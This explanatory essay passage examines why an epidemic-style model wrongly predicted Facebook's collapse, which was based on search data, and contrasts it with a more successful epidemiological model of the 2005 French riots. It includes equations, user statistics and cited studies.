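Six days after the paper appeared, Facebook's data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor published a parody, which Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* quotes at length. They noted that a university's undergraduate enrolment correlates with how often people search for it, and that searches for Princeton were falling. From this they predicted that Princeton would have half its students by 2018 and none by 2021. They also used falling searches for "air" to predict that the world would run out of it by 2060. According to The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback*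 (2014), they added that they didn't expect either to happen.

The parody is a good objection to using searches as a stand-in for numbers of people, but it does not address the epidemic equations. It is also a little unfair, since many people did reach Facebook by typing its name into Google, and students do not attend Princeton that way. One reader of Language Log complained that Facebook could have refuted the paper with evidence instead of mocking it.

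Facebook had that evidence, and some of it was already public. Cannarella and Spechler cited the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2013 to support reports that younger people were leaving. Facebook reported 1.19 billion monthly users for that quarter, 18% more than a year earlier, and 728 million daily users, 25% more. Yet the best-fitting curve had dropped more than a fifth below its peak by January 2014. Comparing the curve with the company's totals would have exposed the problem without waiting for 2015.

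### The users who stayed

Facebook reached a billion daily users in 2015, according to Fortune (2023). It had 1.39 billion monthly users at the end of 2014, 1.86 billion at the end of 2016 and 2.13 billion at the end of 2017, according to its annual results. With the parameters in the table, the best-fitting curve falls to about 0.15% of its peak by the end of 2016, which would be around 2 million people.

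Facebook's parent company, Meta, reported 2.11 billion daily Facebook users for December 2023. Statista gives 3.07 billion monthly users for the end of that year and notes that the number had never fallen from one year to the next.

Meta then stopped publishing regular figures for Facebook alone. Qué!'s *La cifra de los 3.000 millones de usuarios de Facebook* (2026) calls the 3 billion that people still quote an outdated figure from 2023, although Hutchinson's *Meta still has widest social media reach* (2026) again credits Facebook with more than 3 billion users. The company's latest statement is vaguer. In the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had had more than 2 billion daily users "for a while now".

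Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users from July to September 2026, up 3% on the year. That figure combines Facebook with Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, so it can't show whether Facebook itself is still growing. Facebook may have declined slowly since 2023, and Fortune reported that its younger users had been dwindling, but it still has far more users than when Cannarella and Spechler made their forecast.

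### Searches, newcomers and people who come back

Searches fell because people changed how they opened Facebook. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) points out that people used to get to the site by searching for "Facebook" or "Facebook login", but by 2014 more than half of users were opening it on mobile devices, where most used the app. If the number of users rises by 18% in a year while the share who search for the name falls by 30%, searches fall by 17%, because 1.18 × 0.70 is about 0.83. In epidemic terms, the share of users who searched was the reporting fraction, and the model counted its fall as recoveries.

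Better data on users would have removed the apparent decline, but the model also wrongly assumed a fixed population. In the best fit, more than 99% of the people who would ever join had done so by mid-2012. Facebook then had about a billion monthly users, and by 2023 it had three times as many. Bass forecasts are also known to underestimate the eventual number of users.

Another fault is the guaranteed collapse. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, removed it by letting people who had left become willing to rejoin, at a rate α:

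ds/dt = −βsi + αx

di/dt = βsi − νix

dx/dt = νix − αx

The long-run share of people who stay active is now α/ν, or everyone if α is at least as large as ν. In an example by Cooney and colleagues with β = 0.05 and ν = 0.03, the curves for different values of α are practically identical while the network is growing. Later, the network empties if α is 0, keeps half the population if α is 0.015 and keeps everyone if α is 0.03. Data from the growth phase are therefore no use for predicting how the network ends. A short decline isn't enough either, because a network that will stabilize at half the population also shrinks for a while.

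A model that allows users to return to a network can still produce a bad forecast. Cooney and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and colleagues that fitted such a model to the Chinese networks Renren and Sina-Weibo and predicted that both would soon lose active users. Renren did fade, but Weibo later passed 500 million monthly users.

Cannarella and Spechler estimated β and ν from searches for Facebook, but they chose the irSIR model because it fitted a single case, MySpace, a network that had died. Will Oremus called this "the Myspace fallacy" in Slate. To also fit a network that had lasted, Cannarella and Spechler would have needed different equations.

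Searches for Facebook overtook searches for MySpace around April 2008, so MySpace's users had a rival site to move to. The irSIR model includes no competitor, and people leave because others have left. According to Cooney and colleagues, Tanaka and colleagues added a competitor in a study of Japan by treating the third group as users of the new network, so that Facebook's growth drew people away from an older site called Mixi. A forecaster who used that version for Facebook in 2014 would have had to name the rival and estimate how fast it was growing. The model also leaves out changes a company makes to its product, such as Facebook moving its users from the website to a phone app.

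### The French riots of 2005

An epidemic model worked much better for riots in France. On October 27, 2005, two youths died in an electricity substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, near Paris, while trying to escape a police patrol. Riots broke out there and reached more than 800 municipalities over three weeks, even though the rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods.

Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots*, had daily police reports covering 44 days. They counted each incident, such as a group of burnt cars or an attack on firefighters, as one event. In the simplest version of their model, each place k follows

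dλₖ/dt = −ωλₖ + βσₖΛₖ

dσₖ/dt = −βσₖΛₖ

Here λₖ is the expected number of riot events per day, which they assume is proportional to the number of rioters. σₖ measures the people who might still join in, and ω is the rate at which rioters stop, the counterpart of γ. Λₖ adds up the rioting everywhere in France, giving more weight to places nearby. Unlike Facebook's users in the irSIR model, rioters stop at a constant rate, for reasons that could include arrest, fear or tiredness. At the fitted rate, people rioted for about four days on average.

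The main difference from the Facebook forecast is how the susceptible population was set. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues assumed it was proportional to the census number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma, rather than estimating it separately for each place.

With this assumption, six parameters were enough to reproduce the wave across the country. A nine-parameter version closely matched the timing and size of the riots in the 93 *départements* (administrative districts) modelled. Giving every municipality its own five parameters would have required 4,265, and a good fit would then have meant little. Without the effect of distance, the model produced no wave. The fit across the country is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than a fit to one bell-shaped curve, such as the plague deaths in Bombay, because the same few parameters had to work in many places at once.

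The riot model was still fitted after the fact and published more than twelve years after the riots. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues used the whole record to choose the parameters, took the normal level of crime from the record's last two weeks, and picked the census group that gave the best fit.

They did make one prediction outside their data. The police records left out 818 smaller municipalities in the Paris region, and the model predicted noticeable rioting in only one of them, Fleury-Mérogis. They then searched news reports and found that someone had burnt down a kindergarten there on November 6. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one fire and tests only where the riots spread, not when they would end.

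On October 28, a forecaster could have used the census figures to list the towns most at risk. Predicting how long the riots would last also required ω, which the forecaster could not have estimated from one day of rioting. The forecaster could have used a value from the American riots that Burbeck and colleagues modelled city by city in 1978, assuming that French rioters tired at the same rate.
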